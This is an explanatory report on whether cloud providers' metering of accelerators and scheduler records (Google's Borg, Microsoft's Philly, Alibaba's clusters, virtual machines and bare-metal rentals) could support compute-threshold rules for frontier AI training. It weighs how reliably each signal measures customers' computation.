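# Cloud providers' metering of computing power as a basis for governing frontier AI training

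## What a cloud provider can measure and what a regulator wants to know

In cloud computing, a company that owns large data centres rents its machines to customers over a network, for an hour or for years. It records what each customer rents and for how long, and sends a bill. Since about 2023, researchers and governments have asked whether those records could also help govern the training of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A regulator might learn from them who is training such a model and on what scale, and a provider could in principle refuse to supply more than a set amount of computing power. Computing power is called "compute" in this debate, and *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses "compute provider" for any firm that makes computing hardware available for AI work. The term includes firms that supply only their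 own developers, which matters because some leading AI companies run their own data centres.

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "measured service" among the essential characteristics of cloud computing, meaning that the system meters storage, processing or bandwidth, and usage "can be monitored, controlled, and reported". It also lists pooling, in which many customers, or tenants, share a stock of machines. AI developers often rent what the definition calls infrastructure as a service. The provider controls the hardware and meters its use, while the customer chooses the operating system and can run any software on it.

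### Chips, operations and time

Accelerators are chips that perform the simple, parallel arithmetic of AI much faster than ordinary processors do. Familiar examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A node is a single computer, which may hold several accelerators. A cluster is a group of nodes on a shared network that can work together on one job.

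A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts repeatedly as the model processes data. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Both training and inference consist of operations, each a single addition or multiplication, usually on floating-point numbers, so they are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is the total number of operations used in training, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

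Compute thresholds, the total numbers of operations above which a legal duty applies, are 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations. One accelerator with a peak near 10^15 operations a second, running at a third of that speed, would need more than 9,000 years to perform 10^26 operations.

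Developers therefore split the job among thousands of chips for weeks or months. Each adjustment to the parameters depends on the work of all the chips, so they have to exchange intermediate results continually over fast links. In 2024 Heim and colleagues described frontier training as the work of tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, but a single location is no longer always enough. OpenAI had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one held enough compute, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, reproduced on the web page *GPT 4.5*. Developers have also let their training runs last longer, which Epoch AI estimates accounts for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018.

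Suppose a customer rents 1,000 Nvidia H800 accelerators for a day. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* gives the H800's peak rate as 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. The customer's allocation, meaning the resources that the provider reserves for it, busy or idle, is 1,000 chips for 24 hours, which allows at most 8.5 × 10^22 operations. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves. At 50% utilisation, the day's total is 4.3 × 10^22 operations, and the customer would need more than six years at that pace to reach 10^26.

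The bill is the same whether the chips ran at full speed until noon and then stood idle, ran at half speed all day, or did nothing. Epoch AI assumes utilisation well below half, at 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training (the large initial run on a broad body of data) and 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning (a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces what worked). On those assumptions, the same day's bill could represent between 0.4 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^22 operations.

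### Why governments took compute as a proxy

A regulator worried about what a model can do would ideally test it, but testing has to wait until the model has been trained. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because a developer about to spend many millions on a run has to work out in advance how many operations it will take. Heim and Koessler count this among the main advantages of compute as a measure, along with the fact that it is inexpensive to calculate and that an outsider can check it without learning the model's design.

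A threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves out universities and most start-ups, because they cannot afford a run that large. Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost about $70 million, assuming a rental price of $1.80 per chip-hour, which they call rather optimistic. Under Epoch AI's assumptions about pre-training utilisation and rental prices ($1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour), the same run would cost between $120 million and $560 million.

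Chips are also easier to keep track of than data or algorithms. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) points out that large clusters are hard to hide, that a supplier can withhold chips from a customer, and that very few companies make advanced chips or the machines for making them. Use is less concentrated than supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. A regulator who looked only at the best-known laboratories would therefore miss many AI chips.

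A chain of correlations links compute to danger. Scaling laws, which are regularities found in past training runs, relate the compute used to train a model to its loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which the customer with 1,000 half-busy chips would pass on the third day. Heim and Koessler would therefore use a threshold only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would generally choose safeguards based on what that examination found.

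### How efficiency and later training weaken the proxy

The main objection is that a given number of operations yields more capability every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the yearly gain at fivefold from one family of Meta's Llama models (interval 2 to 10) and fourfold from another (interval 1 to 10). *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the lowest of these rates and in about seven months at the highest. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that dangerous training would eventually be possible on small clusters that nobody monitors.

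*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues in partial reply that researchers need compute for experiments to find and validate better algorithms, so restricting compute may slow the efficiency gains too.

Deciding which stages of training to count has also recently become harder. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because later fine-tuning usually added only around 1 per cent. Reasoning models, which appeared from late 2024 and are trained to work through a problem before answering, undermined that premise. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training matches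 an older one with $200 million and $2 million. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many tasks, including coding and search.

These are outside estimates. Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon be a large expense itself. In January 2026, the AI industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed the major gains in capability to reinforcement learning.

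Developers can also use compute after training has ended. A model may do better without extra training if it generates many candidate answers or reasons at greater length, and *Beyond Training* (2026) calls this the dominant way of producing capability at the frontier. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, can yield comparable capabilities below a compute threshold. Whether the small model's total should include the operations used to train the large one is a matter of definition that chip counters can't resolve.

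These objections weaken a provider's meter to different degrees. Reinforcement learning on rented accelerators uses chip-hours, so the provider's count includes it even where a legal definition of training leaves it out. Someone also meters the extra compute used at inference, but it isn't part of any training total. Efficiency gains do the most harm to a fixed threshold. Heim and colleagues reply in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a few heavy spenders will still have the highest capabilities in any given year, as long as scaling keeps improving models. That seems right, but it means compute is a fair guide to who is building the year's largest models and a poor guide to who can reach some fixed level of skill.

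### Who, how much, and for what

A regulator who wants to apply a rule to a training run needs to know who the customer is, how much compute was available to it, how much it used, and what it used the compute for. Heim and colleagues surveyed what providers collect, using their privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The information providers have on these questions gets worse in roughly the order listed.

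Providers routinely know the name on the account, the billing address, the payment details and the IP addresses the customer connects from. A determined customer can falsify much of this. The account name also may not reveal who owns or controls the company behind it, so Heim and colleagues look to the more thorough checks that banks make on high-risk clients.

Availability is the most reliable of the four. To bill customers, the provider has to know how many chips of each type it reserved for each customer and for how many hours, and Heim and colleagues judge these entries highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. The entries also limit how much computation a customer could have done. Our customer with 1,000 chips cannot have performed more than 8.5 × 10^22 operations that day on that provider's machines. If a customer's allocation over a whole year could not have produced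 10^26 operations, the provider can rule out a run of that size on its own hardware that year without inspecting the customer's workloads. A large allocation does not support an equally firm conclusion that such a run took place.

Providers generally have to estimate how much computing power a customer actually uses. They already monitor power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly, and some also record how busy each accelerator is. A customer can distort these measurements by changing how its software runs, though this would probably reduce performance somewhat.

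A provider's records do not establish what a customer is using the computing power for. The customer's code and data would, but cloud services are designed so that providers typically cannot retain or inspect either. The barrier is partly contractual. Terms of service allow a provider to look at customer data with permission, under legal compulsion, or when the health of the cluster requires it, but routine inspection would break the promise of confidentiality on which the business depends.

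Scale alone is a weak substitute for knowing what chips are used for. A customer with 1,000 chips might have used them for one training run, a dozen small ones, or a public chatbot. Even a frontier laboratory may use most of its compute for things other than final training runs. Drawing on media reports, Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the rest to final training runs and inference.

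Rules differ in how much of this information they require. A ban on renting advanced chips to certain companies depends on identity and availability, which ordinary business records show, though imperfectly. A duty that applies to training a model with more than 10^26 operations also depends on use and purpose.

### Recording, reporting and capping

Proposals also differ in what they would require of a provider that meters computing power. The provider could keep records and hand them over only when an investigator has a warrant. A law could require it to report certain customers without being asked. Or it could cap use by refusing or withdrawing machines beyond some limit. Heim and colleagues treat reporting as an obligation separate from record keeping, and restrictions on access as a form of enforcement.

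Metering needs to be more accurate for automated reports than for stored records, and more accurate still for caps. An investigator can check a doubtful entry in a stored record against other evidence before anyone acts on it. For automated reports, Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 per cent error rate in identifying the type of work may be too high, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A cap applied by mistake stops lawful work in progress.

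A cap also has to rely on controls the provider has. Providers can already close an account or withdraw its machines, but Heim and colleagues found that providers could not single out and stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. A quota, the most of a resource that a customer may hold at one time, limits how fast the customer can compute, not the total. A customer with a quota of 1,000 accelerators can still pass 10^26 operations by running them at half capacity for six and a half years, and a customer with 100,000 could do it in under a month. To cap the total, the provider would have to keep a running sum for each customer and separate the chip-hours used for one training run from those used for everything else.

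## How shared clusters at Google, Microsoft and Alibaba allocate and record resources

Large technology companies were metering and capping computing resources in their own data centres well before governments took an interest in training compute. Many teams share the same machines, and software called a scheduler decides which job runs on which machines and when. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes Google's scheduler, Borg, which the company had by then used for about ten years. Borg rejects requests above a set limit and records what each program used. A government that wanted a cloud provider to cap or report compute would be asking for much the same functions.

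### A job's path through Borg

Google's Borg manages machines in groups called cells, and the median cell in 2015 had about 10,000 machines. To process a large batch of data in a cell, a developer submits a job, which consists of one or more tasks that all run the same program. The request names the job's owner and sets a limit on the processor capacity, memory and disk space each task may use. The job also has a priority. Services that the public uses directly, such as Gmail, mostly run at production priority, and batch jobs mostly run at a lower one.

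Borg first compares the request with the user's quota. A quota applies to one priority level and usually lasts for months. Verma and colleagues give the example of 20 tebibytes of memory at production priority in a particular cell until the end of July. If the quota does not cover the job, Borg rejects it before looking for machines. Engineers call this check admission control.

A job that passes goes into a queue, which the scheduler works through from high priority to low, taking users in turn within each level. For each task, it looks for machines with enough capacity, counting whatever lower-priority tasks are using as available. It then scores those machines, favoring, for instance, ones that already hold the program's files or where it would displace few tasks. If the chosen machine is too full, Borg kills tasks there, starting with the lowest priority, and returns them to the queue,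 a process called preemption. Production tasks cannot preempt one another, because that could set off a long chain of displacements. The median task starts about 25 seconds after submission.

Each task runs in a container, a group of processes on which the machine's operating system enforces resource limits. The operating system can slow down a task that uses too much processor time. It generally cannot take memory back from a running program, so Borg normally kills a task that exceeds the memory or disk space it requested.

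Every few seconds, the cell's central controller polls an agent on each machine for a report. Borg stores every job submission, every event in a task's life, and detailed figures for each task's resource use in a database called Infrastore. Google's staff use the database to charge users, investigate failures and plan purchases of machines. Borg does all this without needing information about what the developer's program is for.

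### Reservations, use and the internal bill

Google's internal charges depend partly on what a team reserves and partly on what it uses. Teams buy quota in advance, and high-priority quota costs more. Verma and colleagues also list "usage-based charging" among the purposes of the Infrastore records. *Borg* (Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues, 2020) reports that in 2019 jobs in the lowest tier were free, batch jobs cost little, and production jobs were charged full price. Two teams could therefore run the same computation and receive very different bills.

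Users tend to buy more quota than they need, as insurance against future shortages, and to set limits too high, because a task that reaches its limit may be slowed down or killed. Tirmazi and colleagues analysed a published log, or trace, of eight cells with 96,400 machines in May 2019. They found that production jobs used about 30 per cent of the processor capacity allocated to them and about 65 per cent of the memory.

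Borg lends the unused part of each task's limit to other jobs. It estimates each task's future use, starting at the task's limit. After 300 seconds the estimate falls slowly towards actual use plus a safety margin, and it rises quickly if use goes above it. A task with a limit of ten processor cores that uses only three might end up with an estimate of four, leaving six cores for batch work. Production tasks never depend on borrowed capacity. When an estimate proves too low and a machine runs short, Borg slows or kills lower-priority tasks. In the median cell in 2015, about a fifth of the work ran on reclaimed capacity.

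Reclamation makes allocations an unreliable guide to computation. By 2019 the combined limits of all running tasks came to well over 100 per cent of the capacity of Google's cells. Borg also usually lets a task exceed its processor limit when the machine has spare cycles. Allocation therefore gives an upper bound on a customer's computation only where the provider dedicates hardware to that customer, as it usually does with accelerators.

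### Dividing several resources at once

Borg relies mainly on priority and quota to decide who gets machines. Other schedulers use a fairness rule. With a single resource, the rule can be to give every user an equal share and divide whatever one user does not want among the rest. An equal share is harder to define when one user's tasks need mostly memory and another's need mostly processors. In *Dominant Resource Fairness*, Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011) proposed a definition that several schedulers have since adopted.

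A user's dominant share is the largest fraction the user holds of any of the cluster's resources, and that resource is the user's dominant resource. Whenever the cluster has room for another task, the scheduler runs one for the user with the smallest dominant share.

In the example in Ghodsi and colleagues' slides, a cluster has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of user 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is user 1's dominant resource. Each of user 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, or 1/3 of the CPUs and 1/18 of the memory, so user 2's dominant resource is CPUs. Both users start with nothing allocated, and in the slides' table user 1 gets the first task.

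| Task | Goes to | User 1's dominant share | User 2's dominant share | CPUs in use | Memory in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | User 1 | 2/9 | 0 | 1 | 4 GB |
| 2nd | User 2 | 2/9 | 1/3 | 4 | 5 GB |
| 3rd | User 1 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 5 | 9 GB |
| 4th | User 2 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 8 | 10 GB |
| 5th | User 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 9 | 14 GB |

The CPUs then run out, with user 1 running three tasks and user 2 running two. If user 1 runs *x* tasks and user 2 runs *y*, equal dominant shares require 2*x*/9 = *y*/3, and full use of the CPUs requires *x* + 3*y* = 9. Solving these equations gives the same answer, *x* = 3 and *y* = 2.

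Ghodsi and colleagues wanted a rule under which users cannot gain by lying about their needs. In their example, if user 2 claims to need 2 GB per task instead of 1, user 1 still runs three tasks and user 2 still runs two under their rule. In an idealised market where both users start with half of every resource and trade, the same lie would raise user 2's share of the CPUs from 55 to 60 per cent.

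Users at one search company cheated to get dedicated machines. The company gave these machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of utilisation, such as 80 per cent, and users ran loops of pointless instructions to raise the figure. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence of useful work, even among colleagues. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold would instead want its chips to look idle.

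Dominant Resource Fairness counts only the resources users currently hold. A user who occupied two-thirds of the cluster all last month competes on equal terms with one who arrived this morning, although later variants favour users whose average past use is low.

### Whole devices, all at the same time

These systems treat accelerators as one more resource to count. Google's engineers drew on lessons from Borg when they designed Kubernetes, an open-source scheduler. Kube-Batch's *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)* describes an add-on that applies the fairness rule to GPUs alongside CPUs and memory. Kubernetes and Slurm, a scheduler that many universities and supercomputing centres use, usually count accelerators as whole devices, whereas Borg's users can request processor capacity in thousandths of a core.

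*Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes Philly, a service that Microsoft's product groups used to train machine-learning models. Philly allocated whole GPUs, each to one job at a time, because GPUs then lacked good hardware support for dividing one chip finely among users, and software methods of sharing slowed the work down. A single slow GPU also delays all the others in a training job, because they keep exchanging results.

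A training job also needs all its GPUs before it can start, a requirement known as gang scheduling. Philly collected GPUs for a job as they became free and waited two or three minutes for the full set. If the set was incomplete after that, Philly released the GPUs and tried again two minutes later. It looked first for GPUs on as few servers as possible and on the same fast network, but after several failures it accepted GPUs that were further apart.

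This made large jobs hard to place even when many GPUs were idle. When two-thirds of the cluster's GPUs were in use, fewer than 4.5 per cent of its servers were completely empty. Among jobs on more than eight GPUs, 98 per cent of the delays were due to scattered free capacity and the other 2 per cent to exhausted quotas.

### What the published traces contain

Microsoft's Philly trace covers 96,260 jobs run on a cluster with thousands of GPUs over 75 days from October to December 2017. Jeon and colleagues combined the scheduler's log, which shows how many GPUs each job held and when, with hardware readings taken every minute. On average, GPUs assigned to a running job were active only 52 per cent of the time. For jobs on 16 GPUs, the figure was 40 per cent, partly because the GPUs had to wait for data from other servers.

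Even 52 per cent overstates how much of the GPUs' capacity was in use. A GPU contains many processing units, and the counter on these models showed only whether at least one of them was active, so Jeon and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. It is also a different measure from the share of peak speed used to estimate training compute. A GPU could have been active for a whole hour and still have performed a small fraction of the operations it was capable of.

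Jobs that users stopped or that failed took up about 55 per cent of Philly's GPU time. Some of these jobs were probably useful, since a developer may stop a run once the model is good enough. Still, a regulator who counted all of Philly's GPU-hours as training compute for finished models would have greatly overestimated that compute.

Philly's workload soon became dated. *MLaaS in the Wild* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 82 per cent of Philly's jobs ran on a single GPU. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021) analyses four newer clusters, known as Helios, and finds that the average GPU job there requested more than twice as many GPUs as on Philly.

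Weng and colleagues studied activity in July and August 2020 on an Alibaba cluster of 6,742 GPUs. More than 1,300 users submitted training and inference work. Tasks could share a GPU, and users could request a fraction of one. The median request was for half a GPU, but the median use was 0.042 of a GPU. Weng and colleagues attribute the low use mainly to GPUs waiting for other parts of the machine, especially the CPUs. By placing several tasks on the same GPU, the scheduler needed only about half as many GPUs as users had requested.

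The most recent of these traces is much larger and covers six months of 2025. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared Alibaba cluster with 155,410 GPUs from several manufacturers, on which 81 internal departments ran about 14 million jobs. Departments rent capacity from the cluster and cannot request more than their quota. The resources a job requests determine both its allocation and its bill, so a department pays for GPUs it leaves idle. Median GPU activity for models serving live users was 6 per cent, partly because large generative models can fill a chip's memory while leaving most of its processing units unused. Sharing a GPU between tasks had also become rare.

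Large language models were part of the workload, and generative AI made up 71 per cent of the training. But Li and colleagues exclude the pre-training of Alibaba's largest foundation models because it typically runs on separate, dedicated clusters. They also list Acme, an earlier trace from 2023 that covers six months of language-model work on 4,704 GPUs.

The largest generative-AI job in the 2025 trace used more than 2,000 high-end GPUs at once and over 800,000 GPU-hours in total. If those GPUs were all H800s running constantly at peak speed, they could have performed about 2.8 × 10^24 operations in 800,000 GPU-hours. At 35 per cent utilisation, the top of Epoch AI's range for pre-training, the total would be 1.0 × 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. On that estimate, a cluster of more than 150,000 GPUs ran for half a year without any job that would have triggered the EU rule. The size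 of a company's cluster is therefore weak evidence of whether a frontier training run is taking place on it.

### Quotas and running totals

These schedulers show that a cap on the resources used at one time is workable. Borg enforces such a cap on every job before it starts, without inspecting what the job does.

Quotas have exceptions because they are meant to share machines efficiently. Philly gave a group more GPUs than its quota whenever others were idle, and began to take GPUs back only once 90 per cent of the cluster was in use. Every Borg user has an unlimited quota at the lowest priority, although a job at that priority may wait indefinitely for a machine. In both systems, a team may therefore hold much more than it can count on. A provider that wanted to use quotas as a legal cap would have to prevent this extra use or count it towards the cap.

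A cap on training compute would also need a running total, which is easy to calculate from schedulers' records. Tirmazi and colleagues added up the processor-hours of every job in Google's 2019 trace, using a unit that adjusts for differences between machines. A job that used 20 machines for an hour counted the same as one that used a single machine for 20 hours.

The largest 1 per cent of jobs consumed 99.2 per cent of the processor-hours, and the largest 0.1 per cent consumed 93.1 per cent. An earlier analysis of Google's 2011 trace missed this pattern because it compared the sizes of jobs at single moments. The percentages describe ordinary processors in eight of Google's cells during a single month, so they can't be applied directly to AI training. If accelerator use is similarly uneven, a provider could account for most of the compute by examining a small number of jobs.

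Some schedulers can already cap an account's total computing use. Slurm, for example, lets an administrator set a limit on an account's GPU-minutes and refuse or stop its jobs once it reaches that limit.

Deciding which entries to add together is harder. A scheduler keeps its records by job, but one training run may consist of many jobs, because developers save their progress and restart after failures or changes of plan. Borg has no built-in way to mark several jobs as parts of one project, so its users put that information in the jobs' names. Kubernetes lets users attach labels of their own choosing. Adding up usage by job could therefore miss most of a large run, while adding it up by user would include everything else the user did. To get the total for the run, the provider would have to trust the labels or find some other way to connect the jobs.

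The records contain errors too. Tirmazi and colleagues tested the 2019 trace against simple rules, such as that a job must be submitted before it ends and that tasks cannot use more resources than their machine has. They found occasional violations of most of the rules. A few such errors could matter a great deal to a customer whose total computing use was close to a legal threshold, though they matter little in a study of millions of jobs.

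### From device-hours to operations

For accelerators, the scheduler's natural unit is the device-hour: one chip held for one hour, however much arithmetic it performs.

In a controlled experiment, Jeon and colleagues trained the same image-recognition model on two GPUs in different arrangements. The job processed 114.8 images a second with both GPUs in one server and 98.0 with the GPUs in separate servers. When they added other jobs to those two servers, the rate fell to about 75, because the jobs competed for the same internal connections or network. Each image requires the same computation, so the GPUs did about a third less arithmetic in an hour in the worst arrangement than in the best, although the scheduler would have recorded two device-hours in both cases.

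The record also has to include the chip model, since an hour on a new accelerator can represent many times more operations than an hour on an old one. This is usually possible, since more than 99 per cent of the jobs in Alibaba's 2025 trace requested a specific GPU model. Multiplying the hours by each chip's peak speed would then give an estimate of computing power used, but peak speed can mislead. Alibaba had bought a chip that Li and colleagues call XPU-A, whose specifications were better than those of Nvidia's H20. On generative-AI work it initially reached only 80 per cent of the H20's performance, because important software did not suit its design. Alibaba's engineers then rewrote parts of that software, which improved the chip's performance in serving language models by up to 43 per cent. An estimate based on peak speed would have ranked the two chips in the wrong order at first and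 missed the later gain.

Device-hours still provide an upper bound if each chip belongs to one job at a time and the record identifies the chip. A lower bound requires readings from the hardware. One of the readings in these traces, the coarse activity counter that Microsoft used in 2017, would not have provided a lower bound because it could not distinguish a fully occupied GPU from one with a single active unit.

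### Tenants who work for the same company

Users of these clusters only partly trust one another. Borg restricts which files each task can see, so that programs on the same machine don't interfere with each other's data. Early versions of Borg were worse at protecting performance. Some users requested more resources than they needed so that fewer of other users' tasks would fit on the same machine, and a few asked for dedicated machines.

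The users of each cluster work for the same company, and the traces include information about the content of jobs because the company can look inside them or ask the users about them. Alibaba's scheduler in 2020 had data only on containers and could not distinguish training from inference, so Weng and colleagues examined some of the workloads by hand. For the 2025 trace, users supplied the job and model types. Jeon and colleagues applied more than 230 rules to the output of Philly's training programs to identify why jobs had failed. They also found the training loss of about 2,500 jobs in this output.

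Google runs its public-cloud customers' software inside virtual machines, which isolate it more strongly than Google's own software. Each virtual machine is itself a task on Borg.

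## How public clouds rent accelerators to customers who do not trust one another

The customers of a public cloud may be competitors, and a few may be criminals. Google's own teams can resolve disputes over a shared machine among themselves, but strangers cannot, so a public provider needs stronger barriers between its customers. It also has to convince customers that its staff will not read their code and data. Separating customers from one another does not reduce what the provider can observe about them, but keeping its staff out of their code and data does.

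### Virtual machines and dedicated hardware

Containers on the same machine share an operating system, so a flaw in it could expose every program there. A virtual machine has its own operating system. A hypervisor, the software beneath the virtual machines, divides the physical processors and memory among them and stops each from reaching the others' share. Many cloud customers still use containers, but usually inside virtual machines, so the hypervisor separates them from other customers.

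Hypervisors in early clouds also handled customers' network traffic and storage, and carried out commands from the provider's central control software. David Carne and a co-author explain on Oracle's company blog that this was dangerous because all this code ran on the same server as programs that the provider had no reason to trust. One flaw could expose every customer on the server and open a route to the control software. Oracle moved the sensitive code to a small separate computer connected to each server, leaving the hypervisor only basic tasks, such as starting virtual machines and allocating memory.

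Amazon Web Services (AWS) also relies on dedicated hardware. Its Nitro System, launched in 2017, combines this hardware with a hypervisor that AWS describes as deliberately minimal.

A provider that controls the hypervisor can ordinarily read its customers' memory. AWS says it designed its Nitro servers so that nobody can log in to them, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or open the data in its encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of administrative commands, which AWS logs and audits and which give no access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024), a trade publication, quotes a company statement that makes the same claim about any data customers send to a GPU or to AWS's own AI chips. Because of this design, engineers sometimes cannot diagnose a subtle fault on the live server and have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware.

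The provider can still meter and bill for the chips however well the hardware protects the memory, because it assigns the chips and starts and stops the virtual machine.

### Shared and whole accelerators

Small jobs often leave most of an accelerator idle, so a provider may divide one among several customers. The simplest method is time-slicing, in which the customers' programs take turns on the chip. AWS's *Use multi-instance GPUs (MIG) with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* points out that time-slicing does not isolate the programs from one another.

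Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), a feature of Nvidia's data-centre chips since the Ampere generation, divides the hardware itself into up to seven parts. According to Nvidia's user guide, each part has its own processing units and its own path through the memory system, including the cache and the memory controllers. A customer who overloads one part does not slow down the others, and a fault in one part does not spread. The provider then has to record usage in fractions of a chip. One of seven equal parts, held for 70 hours, comes to about ten chip-hours.

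Nvidia also offers software that lets several virtual machines share a GPU. According to Nvidia's documentation, a manager program on the host allocates the chip's memory and computing capacity, and each virtual machine has a driver, the software through which programs use the chip. The provider runs the manager program. Alternatively, in an arrangement called pass-through, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the driver that operates the chip runs inside the customer's virtual machine.

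Frontier training needs thousands of whole chips, and Heim and colleagues assume it runs on servers with a single customer. Providers can therefore observe the chips that matter for compute thresholds less closely than those they rent in fractions to small customers.

### Networks and storage

A large AI cluster usually has several networks, and the provider has to separate its customers on each one. Ethernet links the servers to storage and the outside world. InfiniBand, or a specialised form of Ethernet, carries the heavy traffic between servers during training. NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, joins GPUs directly, and in recent systems it joins all the GPUs in a rack.

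On Ethernet, the provider's equipment wraps each packet in an outer label that identifies the customer's private network, and delivers it only within that network. Oracle does this on the small computer attached to each server, which also drops packets that carry a false sender's address. Nvidia sells a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, for the same job. For servers that customers control completely, Nvidia has extended the DPU's control to the cards that carry training traffic, so customers cannot bypass or change the provider's rules.

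On InfiniBand, the provider's management software keeps customers' traffic apart by assigning a partition key to each customer's machines. On NVLink, the provider allocates each link to one customer. Nvidia warns that dividing up NVLink does not separate customers on the other networks or in storage.

Equipment that enforces these boundaries can also measure the traffic passing through it. Nvidia's management tools collect readings from InfiniBand, Ethernet and NVLink switches, so a provider can learn how much data moved, between which machines and when. Heim and colleagues write that providers meter the data entering and leaving a cluster and sometimes charge for it. The network's layout also helps show which servers could be working together, since two servers that cannot reach each other are very unlikely to be part of the same training run.

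These barriers protect customers from one another more than from the provider. In Carne's account, Oracle's equipment examines every packet that leaves a customer's server. The provider needs to record only each packet's sender, destination and size, but unless the customer encrypts its traffic, it has to rely on the provider not to read the contents.

Storage depends more on encryption, which makes data unreadable without the right key. AWS says its staff cannot reach customer data on encrypted drives, whether the drives are inside the server or elsewhere on the network. Oracle erases a server's drives when a customer leaves and mechanically destroys discarded drives before they leave the data centre. The provider still knows how much space each customer rents, because it charges for it.

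### Renting the whole server

Some customers rent an entire physical server, an arrangement called bare metal. It suits large AI developers, who want full control over the hardware without a hypervisor. In Oracle's version, no Oracle software runs on the server. Nvidia publishes open-source software for running such a service, called the Infra Controller, and its documentation shows what a provider still knows about a server whose software it does not control. Nvidia lists "The machine is untrustworthy" among the design principles and requires all monitoring to be out-of-band, meaning that it bypasses the server's operating system.

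Suppose an AI developer rents 500 servers with eight accelerators each. The provider's controller assigns 500 machines of the right type and records the developer's identifier for each one. It then sets up the networks so that these machines can reach one another but not other customers' machines. The servers start up over the network with the operating system the developer chose. From then on, the developer maintains that system, installs the GPU driver and runs its own programs.

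When the developer leaves, the provider has to make sure nothing remains on the machines. Erasing the drives is not enough, because a customer with full control can also change firmware, the built-in software of components such as network cards and GPUs. Carne describes how Oracle uses a security card that customers cannot reach and that starts before anything else in the server. The card uses electrical signals to erase and rewrite the firmware of the management controller, a small computer on the circuit board that supervises the server. The management controller rewrites the firmware that starts the main processor, and the server then does the same for the network cards, drives and GPUs. If any step fails, Oracle withholds the server from customers until its security team has investigated.

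The table shows where each kind of reading comes from and who controls the software that reports it, for both a virtual machine and a whole server.

| Signal | Source of the reading | Control with a virtual machine | Control with a whole server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips assigned | The provider's assignment database | Provider | Provider |
| Hours held | Start and end of each assignment | Provider | Provider |
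| Power | Management controller, or meters outside the server | Provider | Provider, if it locks the customer out of the management controller |
| Traffic between nodes | Network cards and switches | Provider | Provider |
| Traffic leaving the cluster | Network cards and switches at the boundary | Provider | Provider |
| Chip counters | Mainly the GPU driver | Largely the provider if customers share the GPU; the customer if it has the whole GPU | Customer |

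Chip counters would be the most useful of these signals for measuring computation, because they come closest to the arithmetic, but they are also the least secure. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the readings that one of its monitoring programs takes from inside a machine, including each GPU's clock speed, memory use and number of memory errors. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics* describes similar software that reads the GPU driver every ten seconds by default. The software's utilisation figure is the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU, so it has the same weakness as the counter on Microsoft's GPUs in 2017.

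When a customer rents a whole server ("bare metal"), these readings would have to come through the customer's own operating system and driver. The customer could decline to install the monitoring agent, switch it off or alter the numbers before they left the machine. The provider could require the agent by contract, but its readings would be little more reliable than the customer's own declaration. Heim and colleagues therefore rate chip counters as difficult to collect on bare metal.

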